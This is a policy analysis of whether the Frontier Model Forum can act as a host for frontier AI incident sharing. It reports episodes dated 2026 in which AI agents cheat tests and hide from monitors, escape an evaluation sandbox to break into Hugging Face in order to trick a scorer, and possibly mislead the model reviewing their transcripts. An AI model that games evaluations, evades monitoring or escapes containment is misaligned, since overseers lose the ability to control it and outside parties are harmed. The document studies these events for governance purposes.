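# Member-funded industry bodies as hosts for frontier AI incident sharing

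## What an incident-sharing host does and what member funding means

When a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) discovers a serious incident, such as a model that has broken into another firm's computers, someone has to decide who else should know. Rival developers may have the same weakness in their own models, the victim needs to limit the damage, and a government authority may be legally entitled to a report. Older industries handed part of this work to a *host*, an organisation that receives, holds and passes on incident information and employs the staff who do this. Many hosts live on *member dues*, regular fees from the companies whose incidents they handle. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a possible host for frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded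 this non-profit in 2023, and its members agreed in March 2025 to share certain safety information. Whether a member-funded body can do the job depends on what the job involves and how much power the paying members have over it.

In a case from September 2026, a developer decided alone whether to disclose an incident. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. The agents traded tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers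 had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

About ten days later, OpenAI adopted its own standard. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may now flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, while complex cases take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership. The final decision therefore rests with executives of the company that has the most to lose from publication, and an outside host might change that.

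### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate three activities that need different institutions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them most clearly. *Information sharing* is a continuing and usually voluntary exchange of safety or security knowledge among organisations. *Incident reporting* is formal notice to a designated authority that a defined event has happened. *Incident response* is containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it.

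| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, often before any harm | After a defined event, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | From company to authority | Varies with the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
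| Participants | Developers, researchers, governments | Developers and regulators | The affected company, its contractors, injured parties |

An example of sharing became public in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information on attempts by Chinese competitors to extract their models' outputs in breach of their terms of service. The wiki episode provides an example of reporting, in which the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. An example of response followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it quarantined the model chiefly responsible, delayed training runs and notified Hugging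 Face.

Existing reporting duties are narrow. California gives frontier developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to officials, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States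 would not cover such events either.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs of this kind to voluntary sharing. It argues that a broad reporting duty would overwhelm officials with trivial notices and discourage companies from speaking up early. It also advises against any sharing scheme that accidentally triggers a reporting duty, because companies would then hold back. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it described itself as not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The Forum's advice makes sense if the aim is candour, but it also means that a member could tell the host about something like the wiki episode without the host informing any authority or anyone at the wiki.

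### The ISAC model

Hosts of this sort usually follow the model of the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which organisations in one sector exchange threat information. The idea dates from 22 May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) on protecting critical infrastructure such as telecommunications, energy, banking, transport, water and emergency services. These systems had become automated and interlinked, and private companies owned many of them. Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners to create a centre that would gather, analyse, sanitise and distribute information about vulnerabilities, threats and intrusions.

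The private sector was to design the centre. Clinton preferred voluntary participation and wanted regulation only where the market had materially failed. The directive's suggested model was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, particularly for its technical expertise and its wide exchanges with bodies outside the federal government. The centre would have no regulatory or police role. Sharing was kept apart from enforcement from the start, with investigation assigned to a separate body at the FBI.

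The directive referred to a single centre, but the government later asked each infrastructure sector to set up its own. Some had formed by 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, and the telecommunications sector followed in early 2000. The National Council of ISACs, a coordinating body formed in 2003, now has 28 member organisations.

This history fits AI badly in one respect, because Clinton's directive was mainly about attacks by outsiders. A bank that tells other banks about an attempted break-in is a victim, whereas a developer whose own agents have taken over somebody's website is reporting an incident it is responsible for. The exchange on model copying resembles the bank's case, because each participant gains by exposing a common adversary. It is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would voluntarily report their own failures.

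### From intake to follow-up

Suppose a developer finds that agents it meant to keep apart have been leaving one another messages on a shared software server. At *intake*, a designated employee sends the host a description through a secure channel, and the host records when the incident happened, which systems it involved and how widely the sender will let the information be shared. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum handles is technical. Its *Privacy Notice* mentions security vulnerabilities, safety classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content) and threat intelligence, and occasionally user prompts, model outputs and online identifiers.

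The host's analysts then *check* the report by asking for logs, trying to reproduce the behaviour and finding out whether they have seen the case before. A host that cannot run the model itself has to rely on whatever evidence the developer chooses to send.

The staff then *remove identifying details*, such as the names of the company, its customers and its employees. This works well in a sector with thousands of firms, but frontier developers have little anonymity whatever the host does, because there are so few of them. The Forum began by sharing among six: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Any recipient of an anonymous alert can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates, and a technical detail or two may identify the source.

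*Analysis* by a host can add what a phone call between two companies cannot. Its staff compare the report with earlier ones, look for a common cause and judge which other systems are exposed. The White House directive envisioned baseline statistics and a library of historical data for this purpose. *Distribution* means getting the result to people who can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum warns against sending too many low-value notices and against failing to tell those who most need to know because nobody was assigned to inform them. *Follow-up* is how the host learns whether its warnings help. It asks recipients whether they found the same weakness and whether the suggested fix worked, and corrects the alert if either answer is no.

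Senders commonly mark messages under the Traffic Light Protocol to limit how widely they may be shared. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, the protocol originated at a British government centre in 1999. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) has led its standardisation since 2015. The current version, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* 2.0, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

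| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, for example the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation only |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community of peers and partners, but no public channel |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information further must first get the source's explicit permission. If a developer marks its report amber, the host therefore cannot warn an affected outsider or publish the finding until the developer agrees, unless the membership rules say otherwise. The protocol is a convention, not a legal classification, so any penalty for breaking it must come from elsewhere, such as a membership contract.

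### What members pay for and what they control

Dues may be equal for all members or scaled to size, as at FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre. Members commonly govern the body as well as fund it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, fees from member firms fund the Forum, and an operating board of representatives from those firms oversees its executive director. So the people who approve the budget work for the companies whose incidents the staff may have to examine.

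The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and other "business leagues". The *Exemption requirements* of the IRS, the US tax authority, call for a common business interest, meaningful financial support from members, and activities that improve conditions in a whole line of business. Performing particular services for individual persons does not count as such an activity, and no private party may take a share of the net earnings. Section 501(c)(3) covers charities and other bodies with public purposes such as science and education, and their donors can deduct their gifts. An initiative can use both forms. The AI Alliance, a network of organisations working on AI, has a 501(c)(3) community that is free to join and a 501(c)(6) industry association that charges dues.

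Its 501(c)(6) tax status does not stop an industry body from warning outsiders, publishing an awkward finding or expelling a member that provides much of its funding, if its own rules allow. The tax rules slightly favor broad membership, since IRS examiners check that a business league's members don't all come from one segment of its line of business. It is debatable whether frontier development is a line of business or only a segment of the AI industry.

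### The case for and against member funding

The best argument for member funding is the members' expertise. A developer's own engineers understand its models better than any outside agency does, and an industry host can put them in touch with their counterparts at other firms. Speed is a second advantage, though the evidence is weak. The National Council of ISACs claims that many centres have shared useful information faster than government partners, but it represents the centres and offers no figures. Trust also matters. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost competitive edge. Dues also protect a host from cuts in public spending. The state and local governments' centre, which had relied on federal money, faced this danger and moved to member funding in 2025.

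However, a member-funded host is vulnerable to members threatening to leave. A *dominant funder* is a member whose withdrawal would seriously damage the body's budget, data or standing. If six companies paid equal dues, losing one would reduce the host's income by about 17%, compared with 0.1% if a thousand paid equally. Long commitments reduce the threat but don't remove it. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria included at least three years of financial support. Member funding can also keep membership closed. Members of a small group trust each other more easily and so speak more candidly, which gives them a reason to keep others out. A board made up of members also has an interest in what the host publishes about them.

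Public or charitable money would solve this only in part. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited researchers from two non-profits to investigate, on terms it set. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to weigh how hard they can press a company without losing the access their work depends on. A host with a government grant would face the same difficulty as long as developers were free to stop sending it information.

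### Three tests

A host passes the *admission test* if it can include or warn organisations that are not members. Membership is often out of reach. The Forum's 2024 criteria, for example, required applicants to prove that they could develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which rules out most of the organisations an AI incident might hurt. To pass, a host must therefore have a standing procedure, in place before an emergency, for warning non-members such as small developers or a wiki's moderators without charging them dues. The warning must reach them in time to be useful, so a public summary months later would not be enough.

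To pass the *publication test*, a host must be able to publish findings that its members would rather keep private. The best evidence is a case in which it did so over a member's objection, and the next best is a rule that lets staff or independent directors decide. A host can still pass if it delays publication while companies repair a dangerous flaw, but it fails if the source of the information can block publication indefinitely. Publishing only anonymous totals meets the test partially at most. California's emergency office will publish such totals yearly from 2027, and they may show how often incidents happen without showing which company needs to change its practice.

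The *discipline test* is whether the host can investigate, sanction or expel a dominant funder. To pass, the host needs a right to evidence beyond what the member volunteers, decision-makers the member does not employ, and a budget that could survive the member's departure. Expelling a small firm is little evidence that a host passes. If the host expels a large member, it loses that member's data and dues, so lesser penalties, such as a formal finding or a suspended vote, may be more usable and also count. A power the host has never used is hard to assess, because its members may simply have behaved well. Better evidence comes from cases where a large member's failure is already on the public record and one can look up how the host responded.

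## The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement

The four companies that launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 intended it to share information well beyond its own members. They told it to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments, and relevant stakeholders", according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they also joined Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection that month in promising the White House that they would tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 is much narrower than either commitment, because only members take part.

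The agreement took about a year to prepare. Forum staff worked with the members' technical experts and lawyers to settle what competing firms could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. They also held trial briefings on material that members had already published, including OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and Anthropic's descriptions of several jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for unlocking something that a model's safeguards should block. Since no company had to reveal a secret, these trials could show whether the Forum knew the right researchers to call at each company, but not whether a company would share something embarrassing.

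The agreement's text is not public. The Forum's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that all six members were party to a voluntary "side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Felstead (2025) found very few public details of how the members share information in a legal analysis of cooperation between AI developers, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Forum has since published a list of permitted uses, but any clauses on confidentiality, withdrawal or penalties remain private. The discussion below of gaps in the agreement is therefore inference from the Forum's own summaries.

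### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information. The Forum says it focuses on major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (tampering with training data) |
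| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

None of the three is an incident as such. The threats in the second row are threats to a model, so they exclude harm that a model does to others. If a developer's agents broke into an outside company, the developer could still describe the gap in its monitoring as a vulnerability, or the agents' skill as a capability of concern. Other members would then learn what to look for in their own systems. But the scheme has no obvious place for the victim's identity, the extent of the damage or the date of discovery, all of which a host for incident sharing would need.

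### What recipients may do with it

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a list of the only nine ways a member may use information it receives from another member. Most of these uses are expressly limited to safety and security.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection tools and build up intelligence on attackers |
| Safe development of models | Close known safety gaps in training, for instance with artificially generated data |
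| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and red-teaming exercises (simulated attacks) |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access and possible misuse |
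| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The published list does not include telling the public, warning an outside organisation, notifying a government or asking another member to account for its conduct. The incident-response entry covers a company's own plans and does not mention the people an incident is hurting. If Microsoft learned through the Forum that criminals were using a jailbreak of another member's model against hospitals, it could strengthen its own defences under the list but would have no stated ground for telling the hospitals.

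The full agreement may well allow more disclosure than the list does. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, and this one might let a recipient pass on a warning if the source consents. The safety-research entry could perhaps cover giving an outside evaluator some of the material. The restrictions also apply to recipients, so a company that supplies information is presumably still free to publish it or warn anyone it likes. The list therefore leaves the company where an incident happened to decide whether to tell outsiders, as it would without a host.

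It is also unclear whether the nine uses bind the Forum's own staff. Staff have already used shared material to write guidance and build test data, as well as relaying messages. A host that sees reports from six companies may be the first to notice that an outsider is in danger, so its freedom to speak matters more than any single member's.

The Forum has good reasons for caution. A collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Limits on how recipients can use the information also make it safer for a company to show a weakness to a competitor that might otherwise exploit it commercially. The Forum also argues, plausibly, that a narrow scope brings together the teams who build the defences, gives them information they can act on and keeps them taking part.

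Competition law is a further worry because it restricts what rivals may agree on or tell each other. Felstead discusses price fixing, market allocation, limits on output and the exchange of commercially sensitive information. Details of a jailbreak reveal little about prices or release plans, but a warning about an unreleased model's abilities may reveal to competitors how far along it is. Felstead observes that the possibility of a competition case may deter companies even where the fear is unfounded. Meserole asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export control law, and on when information given voluntarily to a government agency might become public. Companies' reluctance to bring agencies into the channel is understandable until they know when that information might be disclosed.

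These arguments justify secrecy about jailbreaks and unreleased models, but they are a much weaker case for keeping the rules secret. The Forum could publish a procedure for warning victims, or the clause on who decides about disclosure, without helping an attacker or revealing anyone's product plans.

### Results without figures

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this has helped the firms' efforts to make their models safer. It has also used the agreement to develop resources on "dual-use" prompts, which could equally come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The resources include documents on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for evaluating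 the answers. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

All this is plausible. A technique that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's, so pooling jailbreaks should save everyone time. But the Forum has not said how many items members shared, how many of the six contributed, how soon after discovery the others heard, or how many recipients found and fixed the same weakness. Its published account would be consistent with one company supplying everything and the other five only receiving it. The Forum also has not said whether any member used the channel to report a failure of its own.

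Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI should favour signal over volume, and a raw count of messages would be a poor measure. But outsiders could learn a good deal about whether the arrangement works from the typical delay between discovery and warning, and publishing that figure would reveal no vulnerability.

The best outside evidence on the members predates the agreement. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their White House commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, each at least 60%, compared with an average of 53% for all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

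The members' higher scores are weak evidence that the Forum made a difference, because companies that signed the commitments early also scored higher, and all six members were in the first group to sign. Some indicators measure whether a company has a forum for sharing information and whether that forum covers risks, so membership itself may have earned points. The scores also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be publicly verifiable, for example through a report after six months on what each company has done. The Forum's progress update appeared almost eleven months after the signing and covers the six members as a group.

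### Sharing about copied models

The most specific public example of sharing through the Forum is still the exchange about Chinese competitors copying models, which Bloomberg Law reported, citing people familiar with the matter. The technique is adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It has many legitimate uses, and companies often distill their own models. It becomes adversarial when somebody does it on an industrial scale and in breach of the provider's terms of service.

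Meserole told Congress that the problem was one of security. Distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A foreign rival can therefore use it to speed up AI development, and hackers linked to the rival's government may then use the resulting models against American targets. If the rival releases the copied model openly, criminals anywhere can use it without a provider watching for misuse. Meserole said that efforts to protect US critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation.

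The argument is sound as far as it goes, whatever the companies' motives, because a copied model without safeguards is dangerous even if the company complaining mainly wants to protect its sales. But the motives matter for judging the Forum as a host. A copy is also a competitor that avoided much of the cost of development, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have had reason to cooperate even without a safety concern.

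Their exchange does show that the three categories are flexible. The Forum's published examples do not mention distillation. It fits under threats if gathering outputs in breach of a contract counts as unauthorised access. Lawyers could dispute that, and Meserole testified that more legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Members were evidently willing to share despite this uncertainty. If they can read the categories broadly enough to cover distillation, they could presumably also include an agent that escapes its controls.

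A better test of candour would be whether companies share information that could hurt them. A developer that tells competitors about a successful jailbreak of its own model gives them a sales argument, although they may share similar information in return. The jailbreak repositories may contain such cases, but the Forum has not said whose models the techniques worked on.

### Who can join and who gets warned

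Membership depends partly on what counts as a frontier model. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the launch announcement of July 2023, the founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that definition admits only a company whose model surpasses every existing one. The Forum now uses a looser definition, under which a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Companies somewhat behind the leaders can therefore qualify, and the Forum says it widened the definition on purpose.

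Applicants also need a safety record. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum required them to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They also had to support outside research and show that their internal safety reviews could delay or stop a release. This is a reasonable way to choose companies that will hear about one another's weaknesses, but it would also shut out a careless developer, whose models are more likely to cause incidents and who could gain most from a warning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models, according to Meserole, have been used in cyberattacks, is not a member. All six member companies are American.

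In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also planned to build further channels to industry, governments and others as needed, and to distribute tools too sensitive for general release. In May it was still working to include other frontier companies and exploring what it might share with governments.

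In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed three updates, the latest from May, and none announced that a pilot had begun. Meserole's testimony that month mentioned only members as parties to the agreement. A pilot could be running privately, since a developer testing the channel might prefer not to publicize it. But ten months after the announcement, the Forum appears to have named no outside participants and published no terms for their participation.

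Outsiders have instead received a method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is, published in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The method combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it with CVSS, a widely used scale for rating flaws in ordinary software. The first version is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores.

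A common scale should make sharing easier, because recipients can immediately tell how urgent a report is. But it only helps organisations that already know about the jailbreak, and the most exposed organisations may not. Meserole testified that small and under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking. Meserole also said that the Forum's channel complements the ISACs serving such sectors, but did not describe how a warning would get from the Forum to an ISAC and then to a hospital or waterworks.

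On the public evidence, the Forum does not yet pass the admission test. It has no published procedure for warning outsiders, and none of the nine permitted uses covers such warnings. Successful pilots with other frontier developers would bring in more companies that build advanced models, but would not help the owner of a small website that those models had damaged.

### The board and the missing advisers

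The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one employee from each member company and nobody from outside. Four work in policy or external affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's director is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director of AI and machine learning at its cloud business. The directors are senior enough to get things done inside their companies, but several have jobs that involve looking after their employer's standing with governments and the public, which a critical report could damage.

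At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum said it would set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities. In 2024 it still promised on its website that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work. The current governance page no longer includes that sentence, and the annual report lists no advisers. The Forum seems never to have announced that the board had met or explained why it dropped the promise.

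The loss is limited, because advisers who only "inform" the work could not have overruled the companies' representatives or published anything themselves. But they might have asked in public why the Forum had no rule for warning victims, and a resignation from such a board tends to attract attention. Currently, no outsider has a formal position from which to object.

By the end of 2025, the Forum had published issue briefs and technical reports on risk thresholds, safety evaluations, security practices and third-party assessment. One brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private. An incident host could use much the same categories. However, these documents are guidance, and according to the annual report, the brief on biological tests reflects preliminary thinking across the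 member firms. The Forum has apparently never published a finding that a named member's model or conduct fell short.

The Forum came closest through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the founding companies financed together with philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio develop the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone with practical problems in virus research. Companies, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test, and developers may not welcome its results. But the findings belong to SecureBio, and a separate body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money itself since then. Members therefore seem willing to pay for research that could embarrass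 them when someone else chooses the projects and publishes the results.

The Forum's policy against lobbying puts some further distance between it and its members' interests. When the Forum began, Confino suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that it might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, a lecturer in public policy at Harvard, told Confino that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Meserole took a narrower view before Congress and promised not to advocate specific policy measures, but still urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for information sharing, including the Forum's, rather than create entirely new ones. Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. This is probably right in the short run, but it also favors the Forum, which already has a channel and could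 face a rival host.

The Forum therefore meets the publication test only for general guidance. No public document gives its staff the right to release a finding over a member's objection, and the directors who would settle a dispute all work for member companies.

### Money and discipline

The Forum is small. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, lists $2 million in member dues and $1.03 million in spending, about a fifth of it on legal fees. Much of the surplus came from a slow start, since the executive director arrived in October 2023 and the first other employee in March 2024. According to the annual report, operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one of the two years and 61% in the other, but the report does not show how much of that went to information sharing.

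The Forum does not publish its fee, but the figures fit equal dues of about $500,000 a company, because four founders would have paid $2 million and six members would pay $3 million. The Forum ended June 2024 with net assets of $974,676, enough to replace one such fee for nearly two years. However, more than half of this was $500,000 that the Forum was still owed, and it held only about $403,000 in cash and savings. The annual report gives no later figure for reserves.

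Losing a member's information is therefore a much bigger obstacle to disciplining it than losing its money. Half a million dollars is trivial for companies of this size, and any one of the other five could make up the difference if a member were expelled. But with only six participants, a large developer's exit would leave a gap in what the others know about attacks, and the developer might take a different view of its remaining obligations once it was outside.

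A greater difficulty is that the members control the Forum's board. According to the tax return, each voting member appoints one director, so any decision to punish a company would be made by its own employees and those of its competitors. Competitors might enjoy embarrassing a rival, but each would know that it could be punished next. The return also lists four of the five voting directors as independent. For tax purposes, that mainly means a director takes no pay from the organisation and does no significant business with it, so employees of the companies that fund the Forum can qualify. The fifth was presumably Meserole, whom the Forum paid.

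The same return reports a conflict-of-interest policy with annual disclosures, but no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of the accounts. The return covers a first year of operation, and the Forum said it was still developing its basic documents, so it may have filled these gaps since. A whistleblower policy would matter for an incident host because an analyst who believed that a member was hiding the seriousness of an incident would need somewhere to complain other than a board on which that member sits.

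Failure to meet the membership criteria could be grounds for discipline. A company that stopped publishing its safety guidelines, or whose safety reviews could no longer delay a release, would not meet the 2024 criteria. The Forum has not published a procedure for rechecking members after they join, or any account of questioning, suspending or expelling one. Perhaps it has had no reason to do so, but the public rules do not show who could open an inquiry or demand evidence.

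Judging from the summaries, the only thing members are clearly forbidden to do is misuse the information they receive. This rule protects companies that share, and without it there might be no sharing. But sharing is voluntary, so a company that doesn't disclose its own incident appears to break no rule, and the Forum would have to learn of the incident from another source before it could ask about it.

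## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and Hugging Face does not, so the case shows what an industry host would have had to do for a victim outside its membership. It also shows that a developer may not know it has an incident to report. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

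### How the break-in came to light

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and used these together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI gives these dates:

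| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages on the package server and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert during an ExploitGym run, and staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the server, takes it offline and reports a flaw to its maker, JFrog |
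| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

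The OpenAI staff who responded on 27 June worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or grasp its importance. OpenAI concedes that some of the early warnings could have led it to act sooner.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's first announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), gave only preliminary findings. A week later, OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on four other online services and that it was notifying the services' owners directly.

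By 24 July, AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face's chief executive asked for their release so that the industry could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Hugging Face then published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its own technical report about four weeks later, on 26 August. Hugging Face, the victim, was therefore first to publish both the news of the break-in and a detailed account of it.

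### The outside investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had concealed anything or worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models.

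The investigators had good access within those limits. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI selected roughly the first 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. It later added a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

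The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it, rather than to get the test's solutions, as OpenAI had said in July. A developer that hid its answer keys to prevent a repeat would therefore not have addressed the main reason for the attack.

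The investigation still had serious limits. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. Because they had little time, they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

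OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the engagement. For example, it withheld some details of the main model's training. The investigators kept the right to state whether important information was missing, which is a useful safeguard when a company controls the text.

More important, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, which METR considers a central question for such inquiries, according to The Decoder. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. Public information about the missed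 warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

### What the authorities did

OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a non-profit research institute. But EU rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

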